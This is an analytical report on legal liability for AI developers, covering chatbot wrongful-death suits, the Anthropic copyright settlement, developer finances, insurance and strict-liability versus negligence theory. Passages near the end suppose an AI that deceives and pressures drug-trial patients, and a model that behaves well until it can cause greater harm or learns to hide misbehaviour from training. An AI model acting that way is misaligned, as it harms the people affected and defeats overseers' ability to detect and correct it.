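Seven more users and families sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 California cases, including Raine's, and paused them until they had a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, handled by Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Adding the nine state suits and at least three in federal courts brings the total to at least 45. R.J. Reynolds counted 127 smokers' suits in the 26 years to 1980. OpenAI has faced more than a third of that number in about fifteen months.

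Most of the early lawsuits were over harm to adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, summarises eight of the cases, six of which involve adults. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke a California law against encouraging suicide and that this is enough to make it negligent.

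Other suits involve harm to third parties or bad medical advice. In one federal case, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced a mentally ill man's delusions before a murder-suicide. In April 2026 a judge let the case continue, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Google also faces a suit from a North Carolina couple who say its Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter on a plan to kill herself (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

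A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict product liability claims. Contrary to Futurism's report, service providers can still be sued for negligence, as doctors often are. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will have to prove negligence, so the company's testing and safeguards will matter more.

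### What a chat log can prove

A chat log records each message the chatbot sent to the person who was harmed, whereas the cigarette makers' internal documents did not show what had happened to a particular smoker. The harm can also come quickly. Adam Raine died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly, and his parents sued less than five months later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar that a company pays three years after the harm has a present value of 75 cents at the time of the harm, far more than that of a dollar paid decades later for a case of lung cancer.

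No one can tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. Statistics could show that smoking had probably caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, but suicide has many causes, and the families' lawyers have no comparable figure. In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If they died by suicide at the world average of roughly nine per 100,000 a year, there would be about 80,000 suicides among them every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Suicides among users are therefore not evidence against the product on their own, and each family has to rely on the details of its own case.

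Those details can favour the company, as Adam's statements about his earlier suicidal thoughts do. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, may have a stronger case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. It alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the log supports this, OpenAI could not use its main argument about causation from the Raine case, although a teenager may hide distress from everyone around him.

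Families can often open the account of a relative who has died, but the victim of an attack needs a court order to read the attacker's chats. Judges can grant one quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within eight days of the suit (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). But a victim still has to suspect that a chatbot was involved, and the logs don't establish what the company owed her. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

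### Settlements and sealed evidence

The chat log records what the chatbot wrote, but punitive damages usually depend on what managers knew, and that evidence is in the company's files. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, usually under a court order that bars the other side from sharing them. Much of this evidence becomes public only if the case goes to trial. When a case settles first, as Garcia's did, the documents normally stay secret, and the agreement may forbid the family to discuss them. The next family's lawyers then have to start gathering evidence again, as smokers' lawyers once did.

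A secret payment can still deter the company that makes it, because it costs as much as a public one. But other victims don't learn from it that they may have a claim, and rival companies learn little about what a similar death would cost them. Families can have good reasons to accept secrecy, including privacy and avoiding years of litigation. State lawsuits may reveal more, because attorneys general usually publish their settlements, as they did with Meta.

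In Raine's case OpenAI and the family have disagreed over how much to keep secret. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so that only the court and the parties could read them, because, it said, they were sensitive. In December 2025 it added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI also accused the family of quoting selectively, and publishing more of the record would let outsiders judge that claim.

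### Safety changes since the first suit

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | Garcia sues on the same day |
| February 2025 | OpenAI loosens its rules on discussing suicide, according to the Raines' lawyers | Garcia had sued Character.AI four months earlier |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes safety tests of GPT-5 that use longer conversations | Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a death |
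| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls and easier access to emergency services | The Raines sue on the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines' suit, press coverage of it, and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | The same inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots, and a US Senate bill to keep minors off them |
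| February 2026 | OpenAI says it will let adults name a trusted contact, and announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health | Seven more suits in November 2025, and the grouping of 12 cases |

Both companies announced safety measures on the day they were sued. Neither could have designed them in a day, so the suits probably affected the timing of the announcements more than the measures themselves. OpenAI's parental controls are better evidence of deterrence. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* noted that in August the company said only that the controls would come "soon", but it introduced them within about five weeks. Hooper Lundy describes them as a response to the Raines' suit. But the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry during those same weeks, and the suit itself produced much of the bad publicity, so the timing doesn't show whether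 the suit, the inquiry or the publicity prompted the controls.

Two events are evidence against the idea that lawsuits deter AI developers. If the Raines' lawyers are right about February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules four months after Garcia sued a competitor over her son's suicide. The tests OpenAI published on 7 August 2025 were a real improvement, but nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a death. Garcia's lawsuit might have encouraged the improvement, though OpenAI also had other reasons to want better tests.

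Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors probably cost it the most, because it ended the app's main use for a whole group of customers. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but within weeks of the California law and a day after senators introduced their bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits had helped draw the attention of both reporters and regulators, so they may have contributed indirectly even if the prospect of new rules was the immediate cause.

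The ban should also reduce the company's future legal bill by keeping teenagers out of conversations that could harm them. Cigarette makers could not cut their payments in a comparable way without giving up sales to smokers. OpenAI is in an even better position because it can change a model for all its users at once and keep most of its business. Each death it prevents means one fewer possible claim, and the savings would come within a few years.

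None of this shows that chatbots have become much safer. Mathias Habib died seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls, which work only if parents turn them on. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT. Parental controls would not have helped most of the people in the first eight grouped cases, who were adults. The trusted contact feature is for adults, but they have to choose someone in advance.

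The Raine case has also given AI companies a reason to be less open. In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines' lawyers quoted this in their amended complaint as an admission that the company had hidden a dangerous flaw, and used the GPT-5 test results the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that liability might discourage developers from documenting what their models can do. Six months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests but gave no results. One post is too little evidence that lawyers were the reason for leaving them out, and OpenAI said it would share more about the tests in the following weeks.

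## What AI companies can afford: a copyright settlement, company accounts and insurance

None of the chatbot suits has yet led to a payment of known size, so the best evidence of what an AI developer can afford is a copyright settlement. In 2024, a group of authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for downloading pirated copies of their books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which lawyers on both sides call the largest copyright recovery in American history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

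### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic took the books from LibGen and PiLiMi, two online collections of pirated works. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train models on books they have bought, but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He considered the training fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he refused to rule for Anthropic on the pirated copies before trial, according to Record of Record's *bartz v anthropic fairness hearing*.

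At trial, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 for each of the 482,460 works in the case, or about $72 billion in total. That is more than twice the $32 billion that Anthropic had raised from investors by October 2025, by Semafor's count. The writers, for their part, risked losing the right to sue as a class, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the decision that allowed it. Few of them could afford to sue an AI company over a single book.

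The two sides agreed terms in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the owners about $3,000 for each work, before lawyers' fees and costs are deducted. That is four times the most common award in copyright cases. The owners gave up their claims over past copying, but they can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but did not have to withdraw any models. According to Silicon Canals, it is paying in four instalments, starting with $300 million in October 2025 and ending in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the approval.

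When the parties agreed to the copyright settlement, it was worth slightly more than three months of Anthropic's revenue. A year later, Anthropic was taking in that much every eight days. The revenue and liquidity figures below come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the valuation comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

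| Measure of Anthropic's means | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 107% |
| Total raised by October 2025 | $32 billion | 4.7% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 8.8% |
| Liquidity, end of September 2026 | $146.6 billion | 1.0% |
| Value at its stock market listing, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

*Bartz* is good evidence that a leading developer can pay a very large sum. It is weak evidence about safety because it was a property claim. Nobody alleged that Claude had injured anyone, and a safer model would not have reduced the settlement.

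The authors also had advantages that injured people usually lack. The downloaded files showed which books Anthropic had taken, and copyright law did not require the authors to prove how many sales they had lost. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91 per cent of the works in the settlement, whereas most people harmed by a product never sue. Anthropic could have avoided the claim for much less by buying the books. If each copy would have cost $30, it paid 100 times that price per book in the settlement. The collections it downloaded held millions of books, but the settlement covered only those that met certain conditions, such as timely registration with the Copyright Office.

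### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describes risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) describes more ordinary legal risks: the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from the company in an investigation, and Anthropic has given indemnities, or promises to cover others' legal losses, with no upper limit. Anthropic could therefore owe money over suits in which it is not the defendant.

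Anthropic can give these warnings without putting money aside. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. *Bartz* met both conditions. A developer does not have to reserve anything for a disaster that may never happen, even if it tells investors that its technology might threaten humanity.

Companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, partly because disclosure protects them if investors later sue. Lawyers for injured people could quote the same disclosures to a jury as proof that Anthropic knew of a danger.

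### Cash, losses and commitments

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion. Both losses are poor measures of what it could pay a plaintiff. Most of the net loss came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, because the notes rose in value along with the company. The operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion for the quarter, a margin of 15 per cent.

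Anthropic's $146.6 billion of liquidity in September consisted of cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Nearly all the cash came from investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Its November listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, six times its September liquidity, mostly on computing. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep supplying money. Altria, by contrast, pays smokers' awards out of the steady profits of an old business.

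Google, which develops the Gemini models, can draw on profits from search and advertising. Yusuf's comparison of the *K.G.M.* verdict with Alphabet's earnings implies that Alphabet earns more than $100 billion a year. At that rate, Alphabet would earn enough to cover a $25 billion penalty, like the one in New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, in less than three months. Anthropic would need about two and a half years at its third-quarter rate, even on the adjusted measure. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so its investors would have to fund a payment of that size.

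A developer that depends on investors may fear a large verdict more than Google does, because the verdict could scare investors away when the developer needs more money. Google could also afford the kind of exhaustive defence that cigarette makers used to wear down smokers' lawyers.

### Why AI developers would struggle to pass on the cost

Cigarette makers recovered at least the full cost of the 1998 settlement by raising prices. Smokers kept buying, and nearly every cigarette sold carried a similar charge. AI developers could also add a charge to each sale, because they bill many customers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic earned most of its third-quarter revenue from tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It is less certain that customers would pay the added charge, because they can switch to a rival's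 model.

Recent prices suggest strong competition. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue. Its adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent over the same period, but this is weaker evidence of price competition because Anthropic was also paying high prices for computing bought at short notice.

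Suppose customers switch to rivals so readily that demand for one AI developer's models has a price elasticity of −2, compared with −0.4 to −0.7 for cigarettes. A 10 per cent price rise would then reduce the developer's sales by about 20 per cent and its revenue by about 12 per cent, though the lower sales would save it some computing costs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes points out that the chipmaker Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because it mainly aims to sell more chips. A company that releases such a model may earn nothing when other people run it, and would then have no price to raise to cover liability. If liability made closed models more expensive, some customers would move to open ones, whose developers might be abroad or hard to sue.

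AI developers still have some power over prices. Rolfes thinks Anthropic could keep customers through better products, business relationships and a record of reliable performance. A law that made every developer liable would also raise all their costs at once, as the tobacco settlement did, so they could pass more of the cost on to customers than a single company that had lost a lawsuit could. No developer can recover a fixed debt like the *Bartz* settlement this way, and Anthropic cut its prices while it was still paying the instalments.

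If developers cannot pass on the cost of liability, their shareholders bear it. That strengthens deterrence when the cost depends on safety, because a developer with fewer accidents would have lower costs and could undercut its rivals. When the cost is the same for safe and dangerous models, being unable to pass it on only leaves the developer with less money, some of which it might have spent on safety. Competition also makes precautions expensive if rivals don't take them. Anthropic warns investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

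### What insurers will cover

Insurance can let a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover, but large AI developers cannot buy much of it. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole *Bartz* settlement, so the company had to use some of its own funds. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for an AI-related incident, and that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insuring Anthropic's directors and officers against personal claims is also becoming more expensive.

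*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that one AI company's insurance is similarly limited. People who knew the policy disagreed about the amount of cover, but all agreed it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models and could not afford a mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

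Correlated losses are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, like house fires in different cities, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and a bill close to $100 million every year. If the businesses all use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the average yearly bill is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Few insurers could survive that year, and those that could would charge heavily for the risk.

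Some insurers are therefore pulling back. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS warns that a lack of cover could hold back the use of AI. It mainly compares AI insurance with insurance against cyberattacks, which took about 20 years to mature. According to Semafor, cyber insurers suffered massive losses in the 2010s because they had little history to guide them, and they responded by raising premiums, narrowing cover and improving their models of the risk.

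Researchers disagree about how much cyber insurance improved security. EconoFact says insurers gave better advice on protecting systems once they had more data. CSIS objects that the market never developed a way to check whether customers were safe, so insurers could price the risk but couldn't make customers reduce it. CSIS has the stronger argument on deterrence, since a company has little reason to follow advice if ignoring it doesn't raise the premium. In Michigan, by contrast, fuel tank owners replaced old tanks because insurers could see a tank's age and charge more for older ones. EconoFact expects AI to be harder to price than cyberattacks, because the technology changes so fast that past losses are a poor guide to the most important future ones.

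### Whether more insurance would mean more safety

More liability would increase demand for insurance, and *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that this could leave the public worse off. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and the reporter for the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI. American courts often follow the Institute. Many tort scholars favour strict liability for businesses that supply AI, because victims will find it hard to prove that an opaque system was negligently made or defective. Geistfeld replies that these scholars overlook the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, and under strict liability the AI company's insurer would cover the same injuries again. Customers would pay for both policies, through their own premiums and through higher prices.

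Suppose strict liability prevented $20 million of harm a year but led to $60 million of claims for injuries that health insurers would have covered anyway. If lawyers and administrators cost 50 cents for every extra dollar of claims, the public would pay $30 million to avoid $20 million of harm. At 20 cents, it would pay $12 million to avoid the same harm.

The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to people who use AI products. It is weaker for bystanders, who do not pay the higher prices, and for losses that victims' own insurance excludes. It is also weak for catastrophes, since health and property insurers could run out of money too. Health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from a victim's award, which reduces the double cover but adds legal work.

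Trout asks when insurance reduces harm. Insurance by itself makes a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by making the company pay the first part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore its safety rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

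Trout thinks an insurer could correct many problems at frontier AI developers. The companies are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Each company pays for all of its own safety research, but its rivals share the benefits. A serious accident at one company would also damage the others' reputations, and no company has enough reason to protect the others.

But Trout does not expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance by default, and several conditions he considers important are missing. Insurers do better when losses are frequent and predictable, whereas a frontier AI disaster would be rare and new. The risk also changes with each new model, so an inspection may soon be out of date. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little and check too little. Ordinary policies also usually exclude catastrophes, where Trout thinks an insurer could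 help most.

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers against catastrophic losses. This would work best if developers were liable without proof of fault, because the insurer could then concentrate on how likely an accident is instead of guessing how a court would judge a developer's conduct. He thinks all this would take a law requiring developers to buy the cover. He would not let them meet that requirement through a captive, an insurer they own, because a captive adds little outside scrutiny.

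Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want strict inspections of its rivals. But the developers would also share an interest in defeating claims. Cigarette makers shared that interest too, and the research bodies they ran together served mainly to defend the industry.

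## Disasters that would cost more than an AI developer owns

Insurers will cover only a small part of what an AI developer might owe after a catastrophe, so most of the money would have to come from the developer. A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. That person can lose only $30,000, so liability deters them no more than it would if the accident did $30,000 of harm.

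Judgment-proof companies take too little care, and they may also take up activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electricity company worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. This is one reason Trout would make insurance compulsory, and he cites strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental damage. The Quebec smokers also faced companies that owed more than they could pay when they won C$13.5 billion from cigarette makers.

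### A $200 billion disaster

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines an AI developer that owns $5 billion and might cause a $200 billion disaster. If it takes no precautions, the chance of disaster is 2 per cent. It can choose one of three safety regimes, and the table shows what each would cost it under strict liability. The developer's expected loss is the chance of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion it owns.

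| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2 billion | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

The developer would choose the basic regime, which has the lowest total cost to it. Moving up to the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save the developer only $25 million, although it would save everyone else $1 billion. The comprehensive regime is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer just $20 million.

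### Why negligence may do better

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence would give this developer a better incentive. Under strict liability, extra care only makes the developer less likely to have to pay, whereas under negligence a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, or spend $10 million on the basic regime and expect to lose another $50 million, so the advanced regime would now be $10 million cheaper.

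He also expects a negligence rule to give cautious people inside a company more influence. Its chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following best practice on testing and safeguards gives some protection against ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and decisions may pass to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about legal risk.

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer "a significant rational incentive" to adopt both of the stronger regimes. By his own figures, the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions. If a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would do best to stay with the basic one and risk losing everything, so the stricter standard would make it less careful.

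The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on how courts treat causation. A negligent company can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that when a company cannot pay in full, this can make negligence no better than strict liability, and sometimes worse. In Ramakrishnan's example, the advanced regime would prevent only half the disasters that happen under the basic one. If the developer had to pay only for that half, its expected loss under the basic regime would fall from $50 million to $25 million. The basic regime would then cost $35 million in all, against $50 million for the advanced one, so the developer would choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

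Courts do not always apply the causation rule so strictly. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. If courts reasoned this way about AI, the developer would again expect to lose $50 million under the basic regime, and the advanced regime would again be cheaper.

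*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, published after Shavell's paper, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money. A company near insolvency may as well spend money on safety if victims would otherwise get it. The effect is tiny here, because a dollar the developer saves on safety has at most a 2 per cent chance of going to victims.

### A developer worth $1.5 trillion

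The leading developers are now worth far more than $5 billion. Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, would lose the full $200 billion in Ramakrishnan's disaster. Under strict liability, the advanced regime would save it $1 billion for an extra $40 million, and the comprehensive regime would save another $800 million for $150 million more. Anthropic would therefore choose the comprehensive regime, as would any developer worth more than $37.5 billion. Any developer worth more than $8 billion would choose at least the advanced regime.

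Anthropic doesn't hold its market value in cash, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster, so victims might collect far less than $1.5 trillion. But shareholders would bear that loss, so market value is a reasonable measure of what they have at stake.

The same problem arises with larger disasters. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so under strict liability it chooses the more profitable release. A developer worth $1.5 trillion has some reason to hesitate, because the more profitable release raises its own expected loss from $10 billion to $15 billion. But it will still choose that release if the extra profit is more than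 $5 billion, even though the release adds $40 billion to the expected harm.

Smaller developers still resemble the original example. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. A company that gives such a model away may have few assets, or none that an American court can reach.

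Liability could even make a developer more reckless once a disaster has happened. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to lose a $60 billion lawsuit in three years. Its shareholders will be left with nothing unless it makes a great deal of money first. They would gain if it rushed out a new model with a small chance of earning a fortune and a large chance of causing another disaster. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. He thinks a negligence rule would weaken the temptation, since the company might still win its case and would not want the jury to hear that it had kept taking risks.

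### Whether negligence covers dangers that nobody can prevent

Weil would hold developers strictly liable because he thinks negligence does not cover some of the worst dangers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training and testing before it releases a model, but someone gets round the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. He argues that OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no court can name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

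Strict liability would also reward companies for inventing precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this important because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

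Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not make its model safe enough should not have released it. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. In the AI cases he looked at, no developer had tried this defence. Each said it had taken reasonable precautions.

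That search is only weak evidence, because most of the cases so far involve chatbots and vulnerable users, where developers can point to precautions. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that a company should not have engaged in an activity at all. He expects them to be less lenient about AI than about driving, because people accept the ordinary risks of traffic but have never accepted those of an unpredictable AI system.

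Weil seems not to have answered the 2026 article, but his earlier work contains a partial reply. He argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply in a highly technical field. To find a release negligent, a jury would have to weigh all the uses of a general-purpose model against dangers that experts barely understand. Ramakrishnan's cases show that a jury could reach such a finding, but they give a developer much less reason to expect it.

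Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful work. Suppose users ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often. Weil proposes subsidising useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not prevent these refusals, since the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

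This objection is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophes, because few people have a good reason to ask for help designing a new pathogen. The law could limit strict liability to such abnormally dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously presumably would. The ability to find flaws in complicated software is a less clear case, since defenders need it too.

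Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree more about lawsuits than about whether AI is dangerous. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks highly dangerous abilities are emerging, and that developers need rules and independent checks before harm happens. Weil would still rely mainly on liability, with other policies to fill the gaps.

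### Charging for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He would charge developers for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each patient another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company pays for the whole risk.

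American law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. His proposed award is also 200 times the compensatory damages, while the Supreme Court's usual limit is nine times. At that limit, the patients would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the expected harm. State courts and legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they could not change the constitutional limit on the ratio.

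A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict to be. A jury would at least know how one particular system failed.

Charging developers for near misses depends on how many come before a disaster. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and the law values each death at $10 million, for a total harm of $10 trillion. If developers expect 1,000 near misses per disaster, charging $10 billion for each near miss would cover the harm, and a large developer could pay that. If they expect only ten, each charge would have to be $1 trillion. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his approach fails for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. An AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something much more harmful,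 so the most dangerous systems could produce the fewest near misses.

Developers might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger risk. If new training removed nine-tenths of a model's small incidents but left the chance of disaster unchanged, the developer's bill would fall by nine-tenths and nobody would be safer from disaster. Everyone else would also lose the warnings those incidents provide. Weil concedes that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it. There is at least some reason, because developers can train a model only against misbehaviour they notice, and the model may learn to hide it instead of stopping.

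A court could limit the problem by awarding the extra damages only when the precaution that would have prevented the small accident would also have made a disaster less likely. It could also charge more for each near miss as near misses became rarer. Both approaches require the court to know a great deal about how the developer trained its model.

### The legal risk of looking for dangers

When a developer tests a model for dangers, it creates records that may help plaintiffs prove that the model caused an injury, and that the company knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Cigarette makers' lawyers discouraged research into disease for this reason. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse in AI, because regulators can make drug and car companies investigate their products, while AI developers face no comparable system. The public also depends unusually heavily on AI developers,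 because they employ most of the leading experts and many of the gravest dangers are still poorly understood.

Strict liability would solve only part of this. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence that a company ignored a known danger would still increase punitive damages. Proof that the model caused the harm would also cost the company more, because it could no longer defend itself by showing it had been careful.

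Liability can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what each customer does, whereas anyone can run a private copy of an open-weight model. Criminals can therefore misuse an open-weight model more easily, and victims will struggle to prove which model the criminals used. Under negligence, a jury may hold the decision to publish against the developer, which gives it some reason to choose the safer route, but strict liability doesn't add that reason.

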